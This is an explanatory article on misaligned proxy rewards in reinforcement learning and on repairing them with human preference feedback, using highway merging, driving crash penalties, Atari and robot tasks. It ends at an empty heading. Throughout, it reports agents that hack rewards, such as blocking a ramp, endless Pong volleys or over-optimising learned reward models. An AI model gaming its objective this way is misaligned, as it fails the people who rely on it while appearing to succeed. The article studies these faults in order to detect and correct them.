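# Using human feedback to correct misaligned rewards in applied reinforcement learning

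## What a misaligned reward is and how human feedback can correct it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and the system's designers decide what earns it. That number seldom captures everything they want, so the system can learn behaviour that scores well but is of no use to anyone. One remedy is to show people what the system does, ask them which behaviour is better, and use their answers to change the reward. The method is best known from chatbots such as ChatGPT, though researchers first made it work at scale on simulated robots and video games.

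### Learning from reward

In one example, a computer drives a few automated cars among many human drivers on a stretch of highway with an on-ramp. At each step, the computer receives the state, which consists of the position and speed of each automated car and of the cars just ahead of it and behind it. The computer then takes an action by speeding up or slowing down the automated cars. The traffic moves into a new state, and the computer receives a reward.

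The policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. In most current systems it is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers that change a little at a time during training. A trajectory is a record of the situations the system met and the actions it took, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Many designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally, no matter when they come.

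Training starts from a policy with no knowledge of the task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds, the choices that led to more points become more frequent, until the thermostat heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm, though nobody programmed that rule. The cars likewise learn what good driving is only from the return, so anything the reward leaves out does not affect what they learn.

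### When the reward is wrong

The operational goal is what the people who run a system or live with its effects want it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. On the highway, people want to reach their destinations without long delays. A proxy reward is the quantity that designers specify or measure in place of that goal. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) explains that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise than the real aim. For the highway, an obvious choice is the mean speed of all the cars.

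Mean speed is a reasonable choice of reward for automated cars. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that in ordinary driving, higher speeds go with better traffic and shorter journeys. But when Pan and colleagues trained automated cars on mean speed in a traffic simulator, the larger neural networks learned to stop a car on the ramp and leave it there, while the smaller ones merged.

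A hypothetical example shows why a reward based on mean speed can favour stopping. Suppose 24 cars are on the main road and one automated car is on the ramp. If the automated car merges, everyone slows a little and all 25 cars travel at 22 metres per second, so the mean speed is 22. If it stops, the other 24 continue at 25 metres per second and the stopped car counts as zero, so the mean is 24. Over 6.6 kilometres, each journey takes five minutes if the car merges. If it instead waits on the ramp for an hour, the other 24 journeys take 4.4 minutes each, but the mean journey time rises to about 6.6 minutes. A stopped car can lower the mean speed only by its own small share, however long it waits, while its passengers' delay keeps growing.

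A misaligned reward is a proxy reward whose best-scoring behaviour is worse, by the operational goal, than other behaviour the system could have learned. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, put the same idea as an inequality. Write J(π) for the average return that a policy π would earn if the operational goal itself were the reward. The proxy is misaligned if

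J(best policy by the proxy) < J(best policy by the goal).

In a simulator, researchers can write the goal down and check for misalignment directly. In a working system they usually cannot, so they use people's judgements instead. Under this definition, misalignment also depends on both the reward and the environment. A reward for mean speed might do no harm on a road without a ramp, because no car there could gain anything by holding another one back.

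A misaligned reward leads to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy reward in a way that fails the operational goal. Researchers disagree about what counts as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition and set a strict standard for safety. Under this standard, a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. The paper found that, across all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards meets this standard only if the proxy is a rescaled version of the true reward or one of the two is constant and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. By this definition, nearly every useful proxy can be hacked.

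Laidlaw and colleagues seek a definition of reward hacking that engineers can use. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some ordinary behaviour, such as normal human driving. Training on the proxy then counts as hacking if it leaves the true reward lower than that ordinary behaviour achieved. By this test, the car parked on the ramp is hacking, while a car that merges clumsily, but no worse than a human driver, is merely mediocre.

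The usual response to such a result is to edit the formula by hand. A designer writes a reward, trains a policy, watches what it does, adds a penalty and starts again, a routine that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect is slow and depends on expertise that people in most fields lack. Nor is a missing term the only thing that can go wrong. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, list several other difficulties:

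- A reward often has to guide the learner towards the goal as well as define it, and the two jobs can conflict.
- Some outcomes, such as a patient's death during cancer treatment, deserve an infinite penalty. Standard algorithms break down on infinite numbers, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one.
- Where several aims compete, somebody has to fix an exchange rate between them, and often nobody knows it. How many seconds of delay on the ramp is one episode of hard braking worth?

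Few people could answer that last question with a number. Many could watch two clips of traffic and point to the better one.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability, in three steps.

The first step is to collect people's judgements of the system's behaviour, typically by showing them pairs of short clips and asking which they prefer. These judgements are called preference feedback, a term that also covers ratings, survey answers and reactions such as a thumbs-up. In the highway example, a judge might see one clip of the automated car merging and another of it standing still while a queue forms behind it.

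The second step is to fit a reward model, separate from the policy, that learns to predict how people would judge behaviour they have not seen. This is necessary because a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can score. A reward model trained on a modest number of human judgements can score all of it.

In the third step, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy, using the reward model's scores as the reward. The new policy behaves differently, so people judge new clips of it, their judgments update the reward model, and the steps repeat.

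The second step needs some link between choices and numbers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(return of A − return of B)))

When two clips have equal returns, the formula gives clip A a 50% chance of being preferred, and that chance rises along an S-shaped curve as A's return increases relative to the other clip's. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to calculate the odds that one beats the other.

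In the highway example, let the reward be given once per clip, so that a clip's return is its mean speed. The merging clip has a return of 22 and the blocking clip 24, so under the formula the chance that a person prefers the merging clip is 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or about 12%. If nearly every judge picks the merging clip, the speed reward predicts people's preferences badly. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula, so it will push the merging clip's return above the blocking clip's.

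The formula depends only on the difference between two clips' rewards, as Lambert notes. Adding ten points to every clip changes no prediction, so we can learn from comparisons whether one behaviour is better than another, but never whether it is good in absolute terms. The scale of the reward also matters. If it is measured in kilometres per hour, the same two clips differ by 7.2 points instead of 2, and the predicted probability falls from 12% to below one in a thousand. The size of a learned reward therefore reflects how consistently people choose, as well as how much better one behaviour is.

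The formula is also a fairly bold assumption about people. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) stress that RLHF conflates costs, rewards and preferences, which are different kinds of thing with separate intellectual histories.

### From small experiments to language models

The idea of teaching a machine by human approval is older than the name RLHF. In early systems such as TAMER, from 2009, a person scored the machine's actions as it went along. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, asking people for comparisons instead of scores. The problems stayed small for some years, often with a few moving parts and hand-picked features.

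In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to neural networks. They hid the true reward from the learning system and gave it only comparisons between clips one to two seconds long. A judge could prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they spent three to five seconds on a typical pair. When fitting the reward model, the researchers allowed for mistakes by assuming that one answer in ten was random.

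Everything ran in simulators, and the number of judgements was small:

| Task | Comparisons by people | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors; an author for two tasks |
| Seven Atari video games | 5,500 per game | Contractors |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | The authors |

On the robot tasks, after 700 comparisons the system performed almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. The system improved at most of the games, but with human judges it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared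 with about $25 for computing.

They also ran the same tasks with a simulated judge, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, a human answer was typically 50% to 100% as useful as a simulated one. Human answers were sometimes more useful. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the system learned more from their feedback than it did when trained the same way on the real score. But each result with human judges comes from a single training run, so small differences between human and simulated judges mean little.

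The backflip is the best example of the method's value, since it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for one. The most useful warning came from a test on Pong in which the simulated judge gave all its comparisons at the start of training. The resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play, so its scores became unreliable once the play improved. This is over-optimisation, which means training so hard on a learned reward that its score rises while real quality falls. A reward model is itself a proxy, and a policy can hack it as readily as it can hack a formula.

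A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), first trained the system on recordings of expert play and then used human comparisons to improve on that play. From 2019, researchers applied the method to language models, where it became a standard stage in making chat assistants and the name RLHF became common.

### Learning a whole reward or correcting one

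In all of these experiments with comparisons, human judgement helped to build a reward from nothing. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues covers only work in which human feedback is the sole source of truth about the objective. However, many systems in use already have a carefully designed reward that is right about most things and badly wrong about a few.

Correcting such a reward means keeping it and learning only what is missing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write it as a sum:

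corrected reward = proxy reward + correction term

Any true reward fits this form, since the correction term can be whatever makes up the difference. In practice, the hope is that this difference is simple. Mean speed works fairly well as a reward along most of the highway but fails at the ramp. A correction term that subtracts four points for standing still on a clear ramp would cut the blocking clip's return from 24 to 20 and leave the merging clip's at 22. The formula would then give an 88% chance that people prefer the merge. The correction has to target the behavior that went wrong. Subtracting four points from both clips would not help, because the formula uses only the difference between their returns.

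Correcting a misaligned reward with human feedback differs from an older practice, which Wirth and colleagues describe as learning with advice, where human preferences supplement a numeric reward to speed up training. In that practice, the numeric reward still mainly determines what the system should do. Correction starts from the suspicion that the numeric reward is wrong, and people's judgements are meant to override it where the two conflict.

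The main argument for correcting a reward is that it should take fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. Comparisons take time and money, and a reward model learned from scratch needs some of them just to establish that moving traffic is better than stationary traffic, which the speed reward already captures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings, using a program in place of human judges. In three of them, after two rounds of correction, the corrected reward led to clearly better behaviour than a reward learned from scratch. In the highway setting, the two methods performed about equally.

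The saving also depends on having a proxy worth keeping. For a backflip nobody has one, and people have to supply the whole reward.

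## Testing whether a reward matches the operational goal

Human judgements are slow to collect, and some faults in a reward can be found without them. A designer can write down two or three drives whose ranking nobody would dispute, add up the reward each would earn, and check whether the totals put them in that order. This needs no judges and no training run. It also helps to locate the fault, so that people can later spend their time on the part of the reward that needs correcting.

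### Eight checks on a written reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, drew up eight checks of this kind and applied them to published rewards for automated driving. They gathered 19 papers and studied 10 of them closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

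| Check | Sign of trouble | Failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, as well as for results | Fault |
| Preference orderings | People agree which of two drives is better, but the worse one has the higher return | Fault |
| Indifference points | Taking a risk that people would refuse raises the expected return | Fault |
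| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy keeps misbehaving in the same way, and the misbehaviour earns reward | Fault |
| Missing attributes | An outcome people care about, such as passenger comfort, has no term | Warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same damage, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked right | Warning |
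| Incomplete specification | The write-up omits the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a trip | Warning |

Reward shaping means adding reward for behaviour that usually helps, to speed up learning. At least 13 of the 19 papers used it. One paper's reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

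A safe form of reward shaping has existed since 1999. The designer gives every state a potential Φ, such as its nearness to the destination, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over a long run, these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state), so they don't change the ranking of drives that begin in the same place. Of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight discussed such a guarantee.

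A designer can look for a loophole by editing a recording of the bad behaviour just enough to remove that behaviour, then comparing the two returns. The reward for the automated car on the highway ramp fails this test, because making the car merge lowers the mean speed, which the reward is based on, from 24 to 22. The survey found no catastrophic loopholes in driving rewards, perhaps because designers had already tuned away the obvious ones. In a milder case, a car in a racing game was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track, so it missed the best racing line.

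### Ranking a crash against staying parked

Suppose a reward pays 1 point per metre on a 1 km trip and deducts 100 points for a crash. A completed trip scores 1,000. A car that crashes halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400, and a car that never leaves its parking space scores 0. Nearly everyone would rather the car stayed parked than drove to a certain crash, so the reward ranks these outcomes in the wrong order.

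Knox and colleagues could compare the returns for crashing and staying parked under nine of the rewards they studied closely, and crashing had the higher return in seven. One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point per metre and deducted 0.00002 of a point for wrecking the car. They estimated that crashing halfway through a 1 km trip earned 501 points and staying parked earned none. Such estimates involve guesses about speeds and trip lengths that the papers did not report, but most of the gaps are too large for better guesses to close.

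Another pair of behaviours reveals a subtler problem with a per-metre reward. One hypothetical taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 500 points on our 1 km trip, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

### How much risk a reward accepts

Raising the crash penalty to 1,000 puts the first three drives in the right order, because crashing halfway now scores −500, but this is not enough to make the reward safe. Any policy has some chance of crashing and some chance of arriving, and the reward determines how large a chance of crashing is worth taking.

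The indifference point is the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

return when parked = p × return of a completed trip + (1 − p) × return of a crash

Here 0 = 1,000p − 500(1 − p), so p = 1/3, or one completed trip for every two crashes. Knox and colleagues convert this into a more familiar unit:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

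The 0.5 is the half-trip driven before each crash. With p = 1/3 and a 1 km trip, the car drives 1 km per crash, so any policy that crashes less often than once a kilometre earns more reward than a parked car.

The two published rewards that had passed the ordering check did no better than this. Under one, a policy that crashed every 0.11 km would score as well as staying parked, and under the other, so would a policy that crashed about every 1 km. Knox and colleagues estimated that a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes roughly once every 2,000 km, so a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still score as well as staying parked under the stricter reward. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's, although one was for a racing game and was never meant for roads. In our example, requiring a policy to match that teenager would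 take a penalty of about 2 million points.

One objection is that such a large penalty would teach the car never to move, and this does happen. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies whose only reward was −1 for a collision settled at speeds near zero, and that a richer reward with large safety penalties often made the driving comfortable but overcautious. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a learning problem and doesn't justify misstating the goal. Designers can start with a policy that already drives tolerably, or with a small crash penalty that they raise to its true value as the driving improves. This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues left it to others to show that it works.

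More recent rewards vary in how far they let progress offset a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these terms, a car that arrives twice for every five collisions with vehicles scores zero, the same as a parked car. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 0.75 for each collision and can continue after a crash. A car that collides once and still arrives therefore scores 0.25, which is more than it would get by staying parked. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) is stricter. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision replaces the entire return of its stretch with −5, so progress before the crash cannot offset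 it. These calculations leave out any safeguards a car may have outside its reward.

Later reviews found many of the same weaknesses. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, report that most papers add up their reward terms without giving safety priority over progress. The simplest crash penalties are the same for a scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine of the papers left out comfort, and none adapted the reward to the driving context. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many different terms, including a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

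Abouelazm and colleagues could find only one method for validating a driving reward, the list of eight checks, and they consider it impractical to carry out by hand in a domain this complex. Their objection is fair for loopholes, since somebody has to think of the misbehaviour first, but less so for the orderings, which take a few lines of arithmetic to check.

### When a more capable system finds the fault

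Even so, the arithmetic covers only the behaviour that someone thought to write down, and a system may find behaviour that nobody listed. Pan and colleagues studied how this depends on the system's ability. They used simulations of traffic, a Covid epidemic and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, as well as the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each task to represent the operational goal, then trained policies on nine proxy rewards, each of which differed from the true reward in one of three ways.

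| Kind of error | Example | Proxies tested | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right aims in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological: a different measure of the same idea | Mean speed in place of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope: a measure taken over too small an area | Speed near the merge only | 1 | 1 |

For each proxy, the researchers trained neural networks of many sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The larger networks did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was sudden. At a certain size, the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. For example, the automated car stopped merging and parked on the ramp. A team that tested only small networks would have had little warning of these drops.

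Other gains in ability had similar effects. When the automated cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed roughly level and the true reward fell. In the epidemic, more testing gave the policy better information, but the true reward fell slightly. With one Riverraid proxy, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

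Whether some of these results are failures depends on whose goal counts. In the epidemic simulation, the proxy covered health and the economy but left out political consequences. The larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public may not accept restrictions before an outbreak is visible. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the patient's costs, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. The larger network reduced the risk but raised the cost of treatment by using more insulin. Many patients would choose lower risk at a higher cost, and for them the proxy would be the better reward.

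More capable systems sometimes did better. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the real game, though some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

Checking whether the proxy correlates with the goal does not reliably reveal reward hacking. The two rose and fell together in most of these cases, even for policies that were hacking the reward. Only mean speed at the merge correlated negatively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%. Researchers have since tried to repair some of these rewards with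 comparisons.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers test a reward by training a policy on it and watching what happens. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had done so for their most recent reward.

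Testing a reward is difficult because what a policy learns depends on the training method as well as the reward. Booth and colleagues measured this in Hungry-Thirsty, a game on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

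In one study, researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents avoided hunger. They then changed a training setting, such as the discount factor, and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12. In a comparison of four learning algorithms on 107 rewards, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward that works well in one set-up may therefore do badly in another.

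Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to design a reward for the game. For 53% of them, the best policy under the submitted reward failed at the task in at least some layouts. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when the food and water were close together, but only 14 worked when they were as far apart as possible.

The main cause was that participants in 83% of the sessions scored each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible, but an agent that stays at the water can collect 0.3 repeatedly, while one that sets off for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking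 and never eat. Comparing the return of an agent that only drinks with that of one that also eats would have exposed the error before any training.

Many participants also discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues advise writing two separate rewards, one to state the problem and one to help the system learn. Their evidence comes from one small game. Professional teams have far more than an hour to design a reward, but real tasks are also much harder.

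### Scoring a reward against human rankings

A single wrong ordering proves that a reward has a fault, but gives no idea how widespread the fault is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the designer ranks the same set by return, and a version of Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree:

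score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, and Q is the number ordered in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. Computing the score does not require a trained policy or a true reward.

In the 1 km example, people would rank the completed trip first, the parked car second and the crash last. With a crash penalty of 100, the reward reverses the last two. Two of the three pairs match the human ranking and one doesn't, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. With a penalty of 1,000, the score is 1, the maximum, even though that reward still tolerates a crash every kilometre.

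Including gambles in the set can catch this. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing then has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The reward's ranking matches theirs on five of the six pairs, which gives a score of 0.67. The set also needs variety, because similar trajectories cannot reveal faults that appear only in other kinds of behavior. Recording agents partly trained on different rewards is one way to get that variety. The set need not be large. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200.

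Eleven practitioners tried the score in that game by choosing between two ready-made rewards. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. They also found the work easier with the score. However, the "expert" ranking they had to match came from the game's own measure of success, so the study shows only that the score helps when the ranking is reliable.

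In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game. The participants had to match the preferences of a real person, one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of clips. Six participants saw a score for this match update with every change, and five did not. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the second group. With so few people, these averages are rough, each with a standard error of nearly 20 percentage points. Agents trained on the reward supplied with the game landed on the pad every time. The group that saw the score also reported about 30% less mental workload than the group that did not.

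Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. The researchers then had a program learn the weights directly from the 148 comparisons, and the resulting rewards did about as well as the ones people tuned with the score.

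## Choosing what the feedback will change

Once a test shows that a reward is wrong, its designers have to decide what to change, and only some of their options need human feedback. They can rewrite the formula, add a component learned from people's judgements, or leave the reward alone and restrict the policy.

| Option | What it assumes | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the reward by hand | Someone can write the remedy as a formula | A training run for every attempt | The fault is easy to see but hard to write down |
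| Re-estimate the weights | The reward already contains every ingredient that matters | Comparisons, or several rewritten rewards | An ingredient is missing |
| Penalise marked behaviour | People recognise bad behaviour when they see it | Marked clips, and tuning of the penalty | The bad behaviour takes many forms |
| Add a learned correction | The reward is mostly right | Comparisons, and retraining after each round | The reward is wrong almost everywhere |
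| Learn a new reward | People can judge the whole task from what they see | Hundreds or thousands of comparisons | Training leads to behaviour unlike anything people judged |
| Stay near a trusted policy | An acceptable policy exists, and the reward is a fair guide to behaviour like it | Tuning how tightly to hold the new policy | The trusted policy is poor |
| Impose a hard limit | Someone can define and measure what is unacceptable | Writing and enforcing the limit | There are good reasons for exceptions |

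### Editing by hand

Language models can now do much of the reward editing. A model writes several rewards as code, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods of this kind on simulated robot tasks. Extra rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because the later revisions mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. Changing weights is better suited to fixing a misweighted reward than one that is missing a term.

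High scores were also a poor guide to behaviour. Two of the researchers rated how natural the trained robots looked in clips. In simulated walking and crawling, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

### Re-estimating the weights

Many rewards are weighted sums. If the sum already includes the right terms, human judgements only have to set the weights, as in the Lunar Lander study. Muslimani and colleagues also tried this in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator, where the supplied reward gave overtaking and collisions a weight of 0.5 each. The researchers compared recorded races by how timid the driving was, using measures such as the number of collisions. From 118 comparisons, a program learned to set the overtaking weight to zero and raise the collision penalty to 2.4. Agents trained with the new weights hit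 other cars and left the track less often, but finished further back.

Even when feedback changes only one weight, the new value can be wrong. To make the cars faster, the researchers ranked 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and used the rankings to re-estimate the reward's weight on progress along the track. The usual Bradley–Terry fit lowered the weight from 1 to 0.5, and the average lap became slightly slower. Some pairs did not fit the reward's simple form, and their large errors cancelled out the influence of the rest. A method that limits the influence of such pairs raised the weight to 7 and cut the average lap from 276 seconds to 271.

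The written reward is evidence about the right weights. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers choose a reward because it works in the situations they have in mind. In the paper's example, a designer tests a robot on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot should not rely on the weight the reward gives to lava.

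Inverse reward design turns this into a calculation. It assumes that

P(written reward, if the true reward is R) ∝ exp(β × average return under R of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the test maps)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward. A candidate that would penalise the behaviour seen on the test maps becomes unlikely, while candidates that differ only in how they score lava remain as plausible as before.

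The robot then plans for the worst case among the plausible candidates. Suppose lava could be worth +10, 0 or −10 points a square, with equal probability. The direct route crosses two squares of lava, and a detour loses three points. Lava is worth zero points on average, so a robot that maximised its average reward would take the direct route. In the worst case the direct route loses 20 points and the detour loses three, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

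In simple grid simulations, this robot avoided lava, while a robot following the written reward drove into it. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known terrain types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The calculation requires a lot of planning, and it works only if one of the candidates is close to the true reward. It needs no new human judgements, but without them the robot never learns how good or bad lava is.

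*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that chooses the road scenes in which a designer revises a reward. The designer first writes a reward that works in a few scenes, and the program estimates which true weights could have led to it. It then searches for another scene in which a new reward from the designer would most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. The designer watches the car in that scene and revises the reward, and the cycle repeats. The designer can also add a new term to the reward, in which case the program recalculates its estimate from all the rewards written so far.

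He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts set the weights of six ingredients in the reward for a simulated car, which had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. Over four rounds, they revised the weights using scenes the program had picked, random scenes or the most crowded scenes. In scenes kept back for testing, the rewards developed with the program's scenes led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road. Crowded scenes were less useful, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with their difficulties. In one of the program's scenes, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars. The method requires a simulator and people who can write rewards, so it is more useful to engineers than to passengers.

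### Penalising behaviour that people mark

People who cannot write a reward function can often still point to what went wrong. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues use this ability in ITERS, the method they present in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023). They contrast ITERS with the method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), in which a user repeatedly chooses between two reward functions. That method works only if the user already knows every component of the reward and how each affects behaviour.

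One of their tests was a simulated shop that orders stock every day for two weeks. Its reward counted income from sales, the cost of stock and a penalty for running short, but left out the cost of delivery. The user wanted at most five deliveries a week. ITERS works as follows:

1. The agent trains for 10,000 steps on the current reward.
2. The user looks at its ten highest-scoring runs and marks any seven-day stretch with more than five orders.
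3. The user explains the mark, in this case with a rule: more than five orders in seven days.
4. The program generates 10,000 random weeks that break the same rule, so that one mark supplies many examples.
5. A neural network learns to predict how many times the user has marked weeks like a given one.
6. The agent resumes training with a new reward, which is the original reward minus λ times the predicted number of marks.

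The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which also grows if the user keeps marking the same behaviour. With λ at 0.5, the agent did about as well within 30 rounds as one trained on the true reward, after an average of 4.34 marks. With λ at 0.1 or 0.2 it took longer, and at 0.01 it improved but never caught up. In a small navigation task, though, 0.2 worked less well than 0.1, perhaps because every action then drew a large penalty.

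A program that applied the rule perfectly produced all the marks, and Gajcin and colleagues left a study with real users for later. The inventory result is also weaker than it looks, because a user who can state the rule could write it into the reward. The marks also give the agent no reason to cut deliveries from five a week to three, as a real delivery cost might.

A highway task was a fairer test. The simulated user objected to frequent lane changes but gave only the car's sideways position as an explanation. A car can change lanes too often in many different ways, and the method needed about 123 marks.

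### Learning a correction or a whole reward

ITERS corrects the proxy reward with a penalty, which can only lower it. Preference-based reward repair and residual reward models learn more general corrections from comparisons, and these can also raise the reward for behaviour that the proxy undervalues. All three approaches assume that the proxy is mostly correct.

Learning a whole reward avoids that risk but requires far more human feedback. In another experiment by Muslimani and colleagues, six or seven people rated clips of two simulated robots, and the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons. For a one-legged hopping robot, policies trained on rewards learned from about 5,700 comparisons per person earned a true return of about 1,010, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward. For a robot arm, the gap in true return was still wide with 9,900 comparisons per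 person.

Part of the difficulty is that people's choices also reflect things that do not matter. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a learned reward as

learned reward = α × true acceptability + (1 − α) × irrelevant feature

Suppose α is 0.7 and the irrelevant feature is a confident tone. A plain answer with acceptability 0.8 and confidence 0.2 scores 0.62. A confident answer with acceptability 0.6 and confidence 0.9 scores 0.69, so training favours the worse answer. The learned reward can have this fault even if it agrees with people's choices on most of the collected comparisons.

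### Staying near a trusted policy

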